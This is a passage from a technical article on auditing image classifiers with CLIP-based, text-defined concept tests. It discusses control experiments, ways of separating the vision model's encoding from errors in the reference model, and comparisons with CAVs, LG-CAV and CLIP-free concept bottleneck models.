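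If she tests many occupations, she can also look at those where CLIP's associations differ from those in the vision model's training data. Suppose CLIP links "pharmacist" with women, but most of the pharmacists in the training pictures are men. If the audited scores match CLIP on most such occupations, the links probably came from CLIP. If they match the training data, the defender is probably right. Occupations on which CLIP and the training data agree don't help distinguish the two explanations, however many there are.

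### Checking the labels

The quickest check is to look at the alignment images that CLIP scores highest for the phrase. Their embeddings already exist, so the auditor only has to sort the images by score. She can go through the first hundred and note which show the concept, which contain the word in writing, and which show only something that often appears with the concept. The top images can all show the concept even if the score mostly depends on the class, because ordinary ibex photographs show horns. She should therefore also find pictures of horned species with the horns out of view and see where they rank. If they score about as high as pictures with visible horns, the score for "horns" mainly reflects the species.

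To test whether writing in the pictures is responsible for a result, she can cover it up, as Westerhoff and colleagues did with their sticky notes, and fit the aligner again. It is best to cover the writing only in CLIP's copy and give the vision model the original picture. The vision model's features then vary with the writing while CLIP's labels don't, so the regression learns to give writing no weight. If she covered it in both copies, features that respond only to writing would never vary, and the regression couldn't determine their weights. A result that remains after the new fit didn't come from the writing. If it disappears, she could switch to a reference model that is less sensitive to text. *Dyslexify* (2025) describes how to make one by suppressing the parts of CLIP responsible for that sensitivity, without further training.

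She can also type the concept word onto some ordinary photographs and run them through both networks. In the sticky-note tests, typed words affected most of the models at least as strongly as handwriting did. If CLIP's score rises sharply and the score from the vision model's aligned features hardly changes, the features are preventing CLIP's error from affecting their score.

Checking for the effect of a companion requires a balanced set of pictures, in which the companion is as common with the concept as without it. For horns and grass, this means equal numbers of pictures with both, with horns only, with grass only and with neither. In example A, CLIP's average scores for these four groups would be 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which would show that grass raises the score as much as horns do.

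Balancing reveals this error but doesn't remove it, because half of CLIP's score still comes from grass. To correct it, she has to change the labels, for example by subtracting 0.5 from the score of every alignment image that shows grass before fitting the "horns" probe. This requires a grass label for every image and corrects only for companions she has thought of. She could instead replace CLIP's scores with the output of an object detector. For "nurse", the four groups would be women and men with and without a uniform, and comparing the women and men in ordinary clothes would directly measure CLIP's link between "nurse" and gender.

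## Control experiments that separate the vision model from CLIP

An auditor can balance grass against horns in her pictures only if she already suspects that grass affects the result. Control experiments require less foresight, because she only has to replace one component, repeat the concept test, and check whether the result changes. If the link between ibexes and horns disappears when she replaces CLIP, CLIP contributed to it. If the link remains when she replaces the vision model with one that can't have learned about horns, the original model's knowledge of horns can't explain it.

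A control can't reveal errors in the components it leaves unchanged, so no single control is enough. Researchers have already run some of these controls on text-defined tests, but often in a form that doesn't show whether the tests probe the vision model or CLIP.

### Swapping the reference model

The auditor keeps the vision model, alignment images and phrases the same, and fits a second aligner to a vision-language model trained on different data. She can't compare the two concept vectors $t_1$ and $t_2$ directly because they are in different spaces, but $W_1 t_1$ and $W_2 t_2$ are both directions in the vision model's feature space. She can therefore correlate the two sets of concept scores on held-out images and compare the sensitivities class by class.

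If the result reflects the vision model, it should survive the swap. If it comes from a peculiarity of one reference model, it should change. Suppose she puts both models' scores on the same scale and splits them into a shared part $s$, which follows the concept, and errors $e_1$ and $e_2$. Then

$$W_1 t_1 - W_2 t_2 = F^{+}(e_1 - e_2) .$$

The comparison can't reveal an error that both reference models share. In example A, where CLIP's "horns" score was half grass, swapping CLIP for a second model with a score of $0.1 \times \text{grass} + 0.9 \times \text{horns}$ would lower the grass-only head's sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.1. A second model that also mixed the two equally would leave it at 0.5, and the auditor might take the agreement as confirmation. In example B, where the vision model encodes only grass, the swap changes nothing.

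Vision-language models are likely to share errors because most of them learned from captioned pictures on the web. If photographers usually find ibexes on rocky slopes, every large collection will show them there. The gender links that Girrbach and colleagues measured held across 12 CLIP models. Collections can also depend on each other directly, since LAION's creators used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to decide which image-text pairs to keep.

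Changing only the architecture is a weaker control. Moayeri and colleagues fitted linear maps between the 40 leading principal components (the directions in which the embeddings vary most) of four CLIP models, two convolutional networks and two transformers, that OpenAI had trained on the same data. Each component in one model corresponded almost one-to-one to the component of the same rank in another. This suggests that models trained on the same data share much of their structure, although a concept such as horns may lie mostly outside those 40 components.

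The same researchers also used CLIP models trained on LAION and on YFCC, a public collection of photographs. This would have allowed a proper swap, but they reported only the average fit of the maps across all the CLIP models.

Huang and colleagues swapped the reference model for LG-CAV, their method of training a separate direction for each concept. With a ResNet-18 as the vision model, the directions trained using four of OpenAI's CLIP models separated images with a concept from images without it 76.1% to 78.2% of the time. EVA-CLIP, a later variant, reached 79.9%. These figures are averages over 468 concepts, so they don't show whether the reference models agreed on any particular concept. Two models could have identical averages but disagree on about a fifth of the concepts if each gave bad directions for a different tenth. The directions were also trained on the same labelled images,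 which would tend to make them agree.

Averages are also a poor guide to choosing a reference model. Among OpenAI's transformers, those that divide the image into larger patches gave slightly better directions on average. Huang and colleagues think this is because larger patches favour the overall content of a picture over local detail, but an auditor testing for horns needs the local detail.

### Auditing CLIP as if it were the vision model

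She can also run the same test on CLIP's image encoder instead of the vision model, using the same phrases, classes and photographs. This produces a concept profile for CLIP, which lists how strongly each class responds to each concept. If an odd link appears in both CLIP's profile and the vision model's, CLIP is a plausible source.

With CLIP's text-based classifier as the head, this takes almost no work. The ibex logit is then the dot product of the image embedding with the vector for "ibex" (leaving out the division by length), so its sensitivity to horns is

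$$t_{\text{ibex}} \cdot t_{\text{horns}} .$$

This number is computed without photographs and measures only how close the class and concept phrases are in CLIP's text space. The auditor can compute it for every class-concept pair and correlate the results with the vision model's sensitivities. If the correlation is very high, most of the audit's findings could have been predicted from the words alone.

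That wouldn't prove the findings wrong, because ibexes do have horns and two good classifiers may both use them. A difference between the profiles is more informative. If the vision model's ibex class responds strongly to "rope" and CLIP's doesn't, the closeness of the two phrases can't explain the difference. The aligner still could, as VGG19's implausible explanations showed, so she should check how well its map fits for "rope".

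For a closer match, she can train a linear head on CLIP's image embeddings, using the same labelled images that trained the vision model. Both models can then learn from the same pictures which features go with each class. The words and CLIP's encoding of them stay fixed in either version, so an error in the phrase will affect both profiles.

Researchers sometimes treat a concept direction's agreement with language as a sign of its quality. Huang and colleagues used a language model to find classes and concepts with similar names, then averaged the cosine between the concept direction and the gradient of the class logit. For the ResNet-18, the average was 0.25 for LG-CAV and 0.06 for CAVs trained on labelled images alone. The higher value may mean that the directions are better, but a "horns" direction that is really an ibex direction would also get a high value, because it would align with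 the gradient of the ibex logit.

Canizales and colleagues audited CLIP as a classifier alongside a ResNet-18 and VGG19. CLIP had the largest share of plausible explanations, with the ResNet-18 close behind. They did not design this comparison as a control, and it is hard to use as one because they chose the classes at random for each model. On RIVAL10, they analysed deer for CLIP, cars for the ResNet-18 and cats for VGG19. The number of concepts also differed, from 150 for CLIP to 300 for the ResNet-18.

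Individual results are still useful as warnings. For CLIP, one of the explanations that covered the most ship images combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". An auditor who found "sausage" among a ResNet's explanations for ships would have good reason to check CLIP before blaming the ResNet.

Canizales and colleagues also provide a way to compare profiles. They split the images of a class into two halves, list the $K$ most frequent explanations in each, and divide the number of explanations on both lists by the number on either:

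$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} .$$

They take a high overlap as evidence that the explanations are general. It rules out chance, but a consistent error in CLIP would also appear in both halves. The measure is more informative if the auditor also compares CLIP's top concepts with the vision model's in the same way. Suppose the two halves share four of their top five concepts for the vision model, an overlap of 4/6 or 0.67. If CLIP and the vision model share only one, the overlap is 1/9 or 0.11, and sampling is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

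### Pictures on which CLIP and the vision model disagree

For each held-out image, the auditor has CLIP's "horns" score and the score predicted from the vision model's features. She can sort the images by the difference between the two, look at both ends of the list, and note whether horns are visible. Both scores are for the same picture and phrase, so she only has to judge which one is right.

This works well in example B. Let grass and horns each take the value 1 when present and −1 when absent, with both values equally common. A correlation of 0.8 means that grass and horns have the same value in 90% of the pictures. The predicted score is $0.8 \times \text{grass}$, which differs from CLIP's score by 0.2 when the values match and by 1.8 when they don't. The top tenth of the list therefore consists entirely of pictures of horned animals away from grass and of grass without horned animals.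 CLIP scores all of them correctly, which points to the features, the map or the alignment images.

In example A the list is empty because the prediction matches CLIP's score exactly on every image, including meadows with no animal. The auditor should also look at pictures that CLIP and the probe both score highly, because an error that CLIP passes on to the probe produces no disagreement.

Hu and colleagues ran a version of this control with classes instead of concepts. They sorted their ResNet-18's errors into encoder errors and head errors, based on the label that CLIP's classifier gave to the aligned features. Their method leaves out images that CLIP itself misclassifies.

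Images on which the vision model and CLIP disagree would be useful in an audit. Suppose the vision model classifies a photograph correctly and CLIP does not. If the aligned features produce CLIP's wrong label, CLIP's error may have passed through the map. If they produce the right label, the vision model's information was strong enough to prevent that error.

Hu and colleagues also tested adversarial images, where the source of the error is known because an attacker designs the changes to fool the vision model. They attributed about 90% of these errors to the encoder, compared with about 40% of ordinary misclassifications. Since their method considers only images that CLIP classifies correctly, the wrong labels must have come from the ResNet-18's features or from how the map handled them. This is good evidence that a text-based score can follow the vision model when it differs from CLIP,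 but it doesn't show that the direction for a particular word has the right meaning.

### Untrained networks

The auditor can repeat the test on a network with the same architecture but random weights to check whether the vision model's apparent encoding of horns comes from training. She keeps CLIP, the phrases and the alignment images the same, fits a new aligner to the random network, and compares how well the two networks predict CLIP's "horns" score on held-out images.

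If the trained network has learned something relevant, it should score clearly higher than an untrained one. If the untrained network scores nearly as high, the score reflects the pixel information that any network of this design passes on, plus what the regression can do with 2,048 numbers. An untrained network can score surprisingly high, as it did on one of the synthetic datasets that Uselis and colleagues used.

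The trained and untrained networks need the same treatment for the comparison to be fair. Moayeri and colleagues found that some models produce features with very low variance, which made the fit worse until they rescaled the features. Random weights can easily cause the same problem. Without rescaling, the untrained network might fail for numerical reasons and make the trained one look better than it is.

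This control is common in research on probes, but text-defined tests do not seem to include it. Both worked examples would pass it if training improved the network's ability to detect grass. The trained network would then predict CLIP's "horns" score better than the untrained one, but the auditor would still not know that grass was responsible.

### Shuffled pairs and control tasks

The auditor can also shuffle the aligner's training pairs, so that the features of an ibex photograph might be paired with CLIP's embedding of a teapot. An aligner refitted on these pairs should have an $R^2$ of about zero on correctly paired held-out images, because shuffling destroys any relation between the features and the embeddings. A clearly positive value means that the procedure is faulty. For example, the shuffle may have left many pairs intact.

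Passing this control proves very little, because any real relation between the two models is enough to beat a complete shuffle. The auditor can learn more by shuffling only within classes, which pairs each ibex photograph with CLIP's embedding of another ibex photograph. The aligner can then learn what is typical of ibexes but not which ibex photographs show horns.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 80% of the variance in CLIP's "horns" score comes from differences between species. If the vision model's features identify only the species, $R^2$ will be 0.8 with or without the shuffle. If they also capture everything that varies between photographs of the same species, $R^2$ will be 1 with the correct pairs and 0.8 after the shuffle. A drop shows that the map carries information about individual pictures, but that information could be about something other than horns, such as grass.

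Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a related control for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Researchers had trained probes to predict properties such as the part of speech of each word, and high accuracy seemed to show that the language model encoded the property. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising the labels. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the real and the control accuracy "selectivity". Linear probes and more flexible ones had similar accuracy on the real task, but the flexible probes did much better on the random labels and were therefore less selective.

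As a control, the auditor can give each of ImageNet's thousand classes a random number, treat it as the class's score for an invented concept, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If this probe does about as well as the one for "horns", the "horns" result may only show that the vision model recognises classes. A model whose features identify only the class would get a perfect $R^2$ on the invented concept, compared with 0.8 for "horns".

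Random scores make this control too hard in one respect. Goats and antelopes look alike and all have horns, but their random scores are unrelated. A probe may therefore predict the "horns" scores more easily than the random ones merely because similar classes have similar "horns" scores. Giving related species the same random score would make the comparison fairer. Both this version of the control for text-defined tests and the shuffle within classes are proposals.

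### Random and nonsense text

Kim and colleagues tested the significance of TCAV scores by retraining each CAV against new random images. A phrase has a fixed embedding $t$, so the auditor can instead vary $W$ by refitting the aligner on a new sample of alignment images. She should sample whole classes rather than single photographs, because photographs of the same class resemble each other. If the sign of the ibex class's sensitivity to "horns" changes between samples, the result depends on which classes were in the alignment set.

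She also needs to know what result an irrelevant concept would give. Huang and colleagues used random directions in the vision model's feature space as their baseline, and these found about 5% of the images that CLIP matched best to a concept. This is the rate expected by chance, because the test selected the 100 highest-scoring images out of 2,000 (40 classes with 50 images each).

A direction can beat 5% without distinguishing one dog from another. Ten of the 40 classes were dogs, and their descriptions included "A dog animal with long tails and dark eyes". A direction that only detected dogs would rank an arbitrary 100 of the 500 dog photographs highest, and these would include about 20% of CLIP's choices for any dog description. The trained directions did much better than that, but showing that a direction captures long tails would require comparing it with the directions for other dogs.

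Random text makes a better baseline than random directions because it passes through the same encoder and the same aligner as the real concept. The auditor could take a list of ordinary words, such as the 1,500 that remained after Canizales and colleagues filtered the most frequent words in a set of image captions. For each word, she computes the cosine between its concept direction and the ibex class's weights. If 11 of 1,499 other words do at least as well as "horns", the chance of such a high rank for a word picked at random is

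$$\frac{11 + 1}{1499 + 1} = 0.008 .$$

This holds for a concept she chose in advance. If she tests the whole list and reports every word below 0.05, about 75 words will pass even if none of them is related to ibexes.

Nonsense words such as "blicket" help test for the modality gap. Their vectors still contain the part that all text embeddings share, so a strong response to "blicket" is a sign of the gap. A vector of random numbers lacks this part, so using one as the control would make the response to "horns" look more specific to that concept than it is.

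"Horns" would score higher than most random words in both worked examples, since few words are as closely connected with goats and meadows. So the control shows only that the class responds to something associated with the word.

Canizales and colleagues kept the explanation the same and changed the images. When they pooled images from several classes and types of error, an explanation that had applied to most images of one kind applied to a much smaller share of the pooled set. This is evidence against an artefact that affects every image equally, but CLIP's errors often differ between classes. If CLIP gives lesser pandas a high score for "paw" whether or not a paw is visible, an explanation that uses "paw" will look specific to lesser pandas because of CLIP's error.

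### Vision models with a known answer

With all the controls so far, the auditor has to guess what the vision model uses. She can avoid this by training a model herself and giving it a shortcut.

Kim and colleagues did this for ordinary CAVs. They wrote captions in photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained several networks on these pictures, each with a different share of wrong captions. A network trained with only correct captions could classify pictures by their captions, while one trained with many wrong captions had to rely more on the rest of the picture. The researchers tested each network on pictures without captions, and a sharp drop in accuracy meant it had been using the captions. They then computed TCAV scores for the caption and for the image content, and these scores largely agreed with the accuracy test.

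A text-defined test can't simply copy this design, because CLIP reads writing in pictures. The caption "cab" would raise CLIP's score for the concept "cab" even on a photograph of a cucumber. The shortcut should be an object that CLIP recognises reliably and that has nothing to do with the classes, such as a traffic cone. The control could then run as follows:

1. Paste a cone into a tenth of the training pictures. For the first model, choose the pictures at random from all classes. For its twin, put most of the cones in ibex pictures. Keep everything else about the training the same.
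2. Check that the shortcut worked by showing both models ibexes without cones and other animals with cones. The twin should miss more of the ibexes and mistake more of the other animals for ibexes.
3. Fit an aligner for each model on the same alignment set. This set must include cones, spread evenly over the classes, or the regression will learn little about them.
4. Measure how strongly the ibex class responds to "traffic cone" in both models, using the same concept vector, and do the same for several concepts that nobody planted.

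If the test works, sensitivity to "traffic cone" should be high in the twin and near zero in the first model, while sensitivity to unrelated concepts should change little. If the response came from CLIP, it would probably appear in both models. Training more twins with weaker shortcuts would show whether sensitivity rises with shortcut strength.

Hu and colleagues' experiments with randomised weights also had a known answer, but they damaged the model rather than planting a concept in it. Moayeri and colleagues had a known answer about the pictures instead. ObjectNet consists of photographs taken in people's homes, and its "indoors" scores were significantly higher than ImageNet's. That supports using the test to describe a collection, but CLIP alone could have detected the difference.

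A test that works for a traffic cone may still fail for horns, because a cone is a separate object, whereas CLIP often infers a part of an animal from the whole animal. The auditor could run a harder version, closer to her own question, by using an image editor to remove the horns from every ibex in one twin's training pictures. That twin can't have learned to recognise ibexes by their horns, so if its ibex class still responds strongly to "horns", the test is probably detecting the species instead. However, the editor may leave traces that the twin learns to use.

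### When CLIP's error cancels

Comparing twins seems to remove the problem of CLIP's errors, because both tests use the same concept vector and the same CLIP scores. However, the two vision models may not pass on those errors equally. For twin $i$, the concept scores on the alignment images are $F_i F_i^{+}(s + e)$, leaving out the constant. This is the part of CLIP's score that the twin's features can predict. The difference between the twins is therefore

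$$(F_2 F_2^{+} - F_1 F_1^{+})\,s + (F_2 F_2^{+} - F_1 F_1^{+})\,e .$$

The last term disappears only if both sets of features predict CLIP's error equally well on every image. A shortcut can easily prevent this by leading one twin to encode something that the other does not.

For example, let CLIP's score be $\text{horns} + 0.5 \times \text{grass}$, where horns and grass are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one. Both twins measure horns perfectly. The twin with a grass shortcut also measures grass perfectly, but the ordinary twin measures it with added noise of variance one, so the regression halves the weight of its grass feature from 0.5 to 0.25. On a meadow without animals, where grass is 1 and horns are 0, the average "horns" score is 0.25 for the ordinary twin and 0.5 for the shortcut twin. The auditor would conclude that the shortcut changed how the model represents horns, although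 both twins represent them identically.

$R^2$ is 0.9 for the ordinary twin and 1 for the other, and this difference is a warning that the error may not cancel. But an equal $R^2$ wouldn't prove that it does. If the twin with the shortcut measured horns slightly less accurately, so that its features explained 87.5% of the variance in horns, its $R^2$ would also be 0.9, but it would still pass on twice as much of the grass. The auditor should therefore compare the two aligners on pictures without horns as well as on the whole set.

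Comparing the twins' sensitivities requires another condition, because sensitivity depends on the head. Suppose the twins share an encoder and differ only in their heads, so that one aligner fits both equally well. In example A, the head that uses only horns and the head that uses only grass both have a sensitivity of 0.5 to "horns", so the difference between the twins is zero. CLIP's error cancels in this comparison only if both heads also give the same weight to whatever CLIP confuses with the concept. The safest shortcut to plant is therefore one that CLIP does not confuse with any of the concepts under test.

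### Result patterns in the two examples

An auditor who ran only the untrained, shuffled and random-text controls would probably accept the link between goats and horns in both examples. She could better tell the examples apart by checking CLIP's own scores on pictures that balance grass and horns, and by looking at the pictures on which CLIP and the aligned features disagree.

The table shows which explanation each result supports and whether she would see that result in each example. For the last row, one twin's head uses only horns and the other's uses only grass. In example B, each twin also encodes only the feature its head uses.

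| Result | Explanation it supports | Example A: CLIP's "horns" score is half grass | Example B: the vision model encodes only grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second reference model gives a different answer | An error in one of the reference models | Yes, unless both make the same error | No |
| CLIP's own "horns" score rises with grass on balanced pictures | CLIP's understanding of the phrase, or its image scores | Yes | No |
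| CLIP and the aligned features disagree, and CLIP is right | Missing information in the features, a bad map or unsuitable alignment images | No, they never disagree | Yes, on pictures with only grass or only horns |
| An untrained network predicts the score about as well | The architecture or the regression | Probably not | Probably not |
| Shuffling within classes leaves the fit unchanged | Recognition of the class | No, if grass or horns vary within classes | No, if grass varies within classes |
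| "Horns" ranks no higher than unrelated words | The shared part of text embeddings, or no real link | No | No |
| Both twins respond to "horns", although only one uses them | CLIP, the map or the alignment images | Yes, 0.5 for both | Yes, 1 for the horns twin and 0.8 for the grass twin |

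## Comparison with concept directions learned without CLIP

An auditor can learn a direction for "horns" from labelled photographs, without using CLIP, by training an ordinary CAV. She can then compare it with the direction she got from text. To train the CAV, she collects photographs with and without horns that are otherwise as alike as possible, for example horned and hornless goats, with half of each group on grass. She trains a linear classifier on their features from the layer used in the text-defined test. The classifier's weights are the human-labelled direction $v$.

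Before comparing the two directions, she should test the classifier on balanced photographs that it hasn't seen. In example B, the vision model encodes only grass, which gives no information about horns in a balanced set. The classifier can therefore only guess, so this check is enough to show that there is no human-labelled direction worth comparing. The text-defined test would still give a sensitivity of 0.8.

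### Cosines, scores and sensitivities

If the classifier works, she can start by computing the cosine between $v$ and the text-defined direction $Wt$. Two random directions in a ResNet-50's 2,048-dimensional feature space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.2 is far above chance. It's harder to say what counts as high, because a CAV trained on a few dozen photographs is noisy, which limits its cosine with any other direction.

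She can estimate the limit by training two CAVs on separate halves of her photographs. If their cosine is 0.4 and their errors are independent, each has a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.4} = 0.63$ with the direction she would get from unlimited photographs. A text-defined direction with a cosine of 0.6 to either CAV would then be close to the limit.

Next, she can score the same held-out images with both directions and correlate the scores. To compare sensitivities, she scales both directions to unit length and takes their dot products with the head's weights for each class. The text vector is fixed, so she can't check it by retraining. She can instead retrain the CAV on resampled photographs to get a range of sensitivities for the ibex class, then check whether the text-defined value falls inside it.

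Two directions can score images almost identically and still give different sensitivities. Let $d$ be the difference between them, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the features on the held-out images, and $w$ the head's weights for a class. The difference between the two scores has variance

$$d^{\top} \Sigma d ,$$

while the difference between the two sensitivities is $w \cdot d$. If the features hardly vary along $d$ in these images, the scores will agree closely, but the head may still have a large weight along $d$.

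In example A, the text-defined direction is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the true horns direction is $(0, 1)$, with grass as the first coordinate. On ordinary photographs, where grass and horns have a correlation of 0.8 and equal variances, scores along the two directions have a correlation of 0.95, which would satisfy most auditors. But a head that uses only grass has a sensitivity of 0.71 to the text-defined direction, after scaling, and zero to the true horns direction. On balanced photographs, the correlation between the scores falls to 0.71, so balancing the test set reveals much of the problem.

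Balancing can't replace comparing sensitivities, because the directions may also differ along features that barely vary across her photographs. Comparing sensitivities for one class tests only one component of $d$, so she should compare them for many classes.

### Agreement with RIVAL10's labels

The best-known comparison between text-defined tests and human labels covers only scores. Moayeri and colleagues checked the ResNet-50's concept scores against RIVAL10's attribute labels but trained nothing on those labels. The AUROC averaged 0.8, was at least 0.75 for 72% of the 28 attributes, and was nearly perfect for some object parts.

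This is evidence because people, rather than CLIP, decided which answers were right. If CLIP's representation of "horns" were unrelated to what the annotators saw, the AUROC for horns should have been near 0.5. The ResNet-50's features must therefore contain information that correlates with many of these attributes. As an earlier section showed, that information could still be the class, since the comparison runs across all ten classes.

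The figure also has no upper bound to compare it with. A CAV trained on RIVAL10's own labels would show how well any linear direction can detect each attribute in the ResNet-50's features. Suppose the text-defined score for an attribute were 0.75. If the CAV reached 0.95, the features would contain information that the text-defined direction missed. If the CAV also reached only 0.75, the features would probably be the limit. Moayeri and colleagues don't report this comparison, so we can't tell from a low AUROC for a colour whether the ResNet-50 encodes colour.

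Their concept bottleneck model, which classifies using only the 28 scores, did nearly as well as a classifier given the true attribute labels (93.8% against 94.5%), but the two may succeed for different reasons. The true labels contain only what the annotators marked. The scores are graded numbers computed from the features of a network that already separates these classes well, and they can carry information about the class unrelated to the named attributes.

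A bottleneck can be accurate even if its concepts are meaningless. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a linear classifier can do well on a randomly initialised concept layer if the layer is large enough. The layer here has only 28 scores, but there are only ten classes to separate, so the finding may still apply. Repeating the experiment with 28 random directions, or with 28 words unrelated to the pictures, would show how much of the 93.8% depends on the attributes. Even with these controls, the accuracy would be that of the bottleneck's new head, not the ResNet-50's own.

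### LG-CAV and image-trained CAVs

Huang and colleagues compared text-guided and image-trained directions on a much larger scale. They used Broden, a collection of 63,305 images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts. To get clean examples, they kept only images labelled with a single concept, which left 17,746 images and 468 concepts. They trained the directions for each concept on 20 labelled images and tested them on the rest. All nine vision models had been trained on ImageNet.

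For eight of the nine vision models, the table shows how accurately the concept directions separate images with the concept from an equal number without it, and their average cosine with the gradient of a similarly named class. "Text-to-concept" here means the version with the reverse map.

| Vision model | Accuracy: image-trained CAV | Accuracy: text-to-concept | Accuracy: LG-CAV | Cosine: image-trained CAV | Cosine: text-to-concept | Cosine: LG-CAV |
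|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 70.0% | 77.5% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-34 | 69.3% | 71.4% | 76.0% | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 71.3% | 72.4% | 76.5% | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| DenseNet-121 | 72.5% | 73.7% | 79.1% | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| DenseNet-169 | 72.7% | 74.2% | 77.3% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| VGG-13 | 67.4% | 68.4% | 70.7% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| VGG-19 | 69.6% | 70.2% | 73.5% | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
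| ViT-B | 65.4% | 67.2% | 70.5% | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

LG-CAV beats the image-trained CAV by 3 to 9 points of accuracy on every model, with standard deviations below 1 point over four runs. It also does better at an intermediate layer of the ResNet-18, where its accuracy is 71.0%, compared with 64.7% for the image-trained CAV. Since people labeled the test images, this shows that CLIP's scores add useful information about the average Broden concept.

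But the CAVs in this comparison are deliberately weak. Huang and colleagues trained them on only 20 labelled images to imitate a shortage, and they show that CAVs improve with more. LG-CAV used the same 20 images plus CLIP's scores, so the comparison doesn't test whether text alone can replace a good labelled set. OA-TCAV, an improved way of training CAVs that uses adversarial training and no text, was also more accurate than text-to-concept on all eight models in the table.

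The images without the concept were random pictures of other concepts. A direction that responds to pasture would separate horned animals from kitchens and staircases quite well, so the accuracies are weak evidence that a direction isolates a concept from its usual surroundings.

The cosines are even harder to interpret. A direction trained on 20 images is noisy, so it has a low cosine with almost everything, including the right class. Part of LG-CAV's advantage probably comes from having less noise. Less noise probably also explains part of its advantage in the signs of the sensitivities. Depending on the model, 76% to 90% of related pairs had a positive sensitivity with image-trained CAVs, compared with 94% to 99% with LG-CAV.

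For an audit, the most useful number would be how closely each concept's text-defined direction agrees with its CAV when the CAV is trained on plenty of images. Huang and colleagues had what they needed to compute this for at least the larger Broden concepts, but averages of quality don't measure it.

### A bottleneck model without CLIP

Some recent methods name concepts in words without using CLIP. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) uses the names of the classes that the vision model already predicts.

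1. Put each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names into the phrase "an image of a {}" and embed it with MiniLM, a small text encoder trained on over a billion pairs of texts and no images. Each embedding has 384 dimensions.
2. Train a small nonlinear network to map the vision model's features into this text space. An image's score for a class is the cosine between its mapped features and the class's embedding.
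3. Choose the network's weights so that these scores reproduce the probabilities that the vision model's own head gives to the classes. This step uses the ImageNet training images but not their labels.
4. Embed any other word with MiniLM. Its cosine with the mapped features is the concept score.
5. To predict a class from the concepts, weight each concept by the similarity between its embedding and the class name's embedding.

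Sammani and colleagues applied this method to 40 classifiers, with 20,000 common English words as concepts. They removed class names, their synonyms and broader terms such as "fish". Steps 1 to 3 lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points on average. The full bottleneck reached 86.4% with the best classifier and 73.9% with a ResNet-50, whose original accuracy was 76.1%. The best CLIP-based bottleneck in their comparison reached 79.5%, but much of the gap between that and 86.4% comes from the classifiers under their bottlenecks, which had been trained on ImageNet's labels.

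Unlike the affine aligner, this method takes the head into account, so randomising the head's weights would change the concept scores. It also avoids CLIP's image errors, such as labelling an object by the text on a sticky note attached to it, because MiniLM doesn't process images.

The concept scores, however, contain no information beyond the class scores. A thousand class embeddings will almost certainly span a 384-dimensional space, so one can write the embedding of "horns" as a weighted sum of class embeddings $u_k$. With $m(x)$ for the mapped features of an image, scaled to length one,

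$$m(x) \cdot t = m(x) \cdot \sum_k a_k u_k = \sum_k a_k \left( m(x) \cdot u_k \right) .$$

The weights $a_k$ depend only on MiniLM. Suppose "horns" equals $0.5 \times \text{ibex} + 0.4 \times \text{ram}$. A photograph with a class score of 0.8 for ibex and 0.3 for ram then gets 0.52 for "horns", whether or not horns are visible in it. The encoder may represent horns in detail, but this test can detect only what affects the class scores.

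For example, the top concept for a photograph of a dumbbell was "lift arm on the side". Sammani and colleagues attribute this to a known bias that arises because many training pictures of dumbbells include the arm that lifts them. The classifier may well have that bias, but the text encoder also links dumbbells with lifting, so a classifier trained on dumbbells without arms could easily receive the same explanation.

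Mistakes about word meaning show MiniLM's influence more clearly. For the drake, a duck, the concepts included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates the word more strongly with the musician than with the bird. For the African grey, a parrot, they included "Ethiopian" and "purple". Sammani and colleagues say that such associations contribute only about 0.01% of the prediction score and are rarer with a concept list written for ImageNet.

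The bottleneck's accuracy doesn't check the meanings either. If $C$ holds the concept embeddings and $U$ the class embeddings, one per row, the class scores are

$$m(x)\, C^{\top} C\, U^{\top} .$$

If $C^{\top} C$ were the identity matrix, the concepts would cancel out and the class scores from step 2 would be unchanged. High accuracy shows that passing through 20,000 words does little damage to the classification. Although the method is meant to avoid CLIP, Sammani and colleagues checked the concepts themselves by comparing them with CLIP's. They found a normalised mutual information of 0.68 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement.

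The method uses no reference model for images, and it uses MiniLM instead of CLIP for text. This makes it a useful check on CLIP-based results, because MiniLM's mistakes should differ from CLIP's mistakes about pictures. It's less suitable for small sets of classes, such as the ten in EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset to which Sammani and colleagues also apply it. Ten class names span at most ten of MiniLM's 384 embedding dimensions, and matching the classifier's probabilities puts little constraint on the rest, where much of a concept's embedding may lie.

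### Labels from an object detector

Shi and colleagues take their image labels from OWLv2, an open-vocabulary object detector that draws boxes around whatever objects the user names. A concept counts as present if OWLv2 detects it with enough confidence. They train one concept layer on CLIP's image embeddings to predict these labels, and a second on CLIP's text embeddings to predict each concept's similarity to the text, as measured by a sentence encoder. The model then picks the class whose concept scores best match the image's. With five concepts per decision, it averaged 71.1% accuracy over four datasets, against 68.6% for the best earlier concept bottleneck model. Most of the gain came from ImageNet, and it did slightly worse on the bird photographs in CUB.

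This does little to remove the reference model. CLIP supplies the features, the sentence encoder supplies the links between words, and OWLv2 builds on an image-text model from the same family as CLIP. In one variant, Shi and colleagues replaced CLIP's image encoder with DINOv2, but had to pair it with SigLIP2's text encoder.

An auditor could still train a probe on the vision model's features to predict the detector's "horns" labels. A detector has to mark a region, so it should be less likely than CLIP to infer horns from the rest of the goat. People checked 151 images and found that 90.7% of the detector's positive labels were correct.

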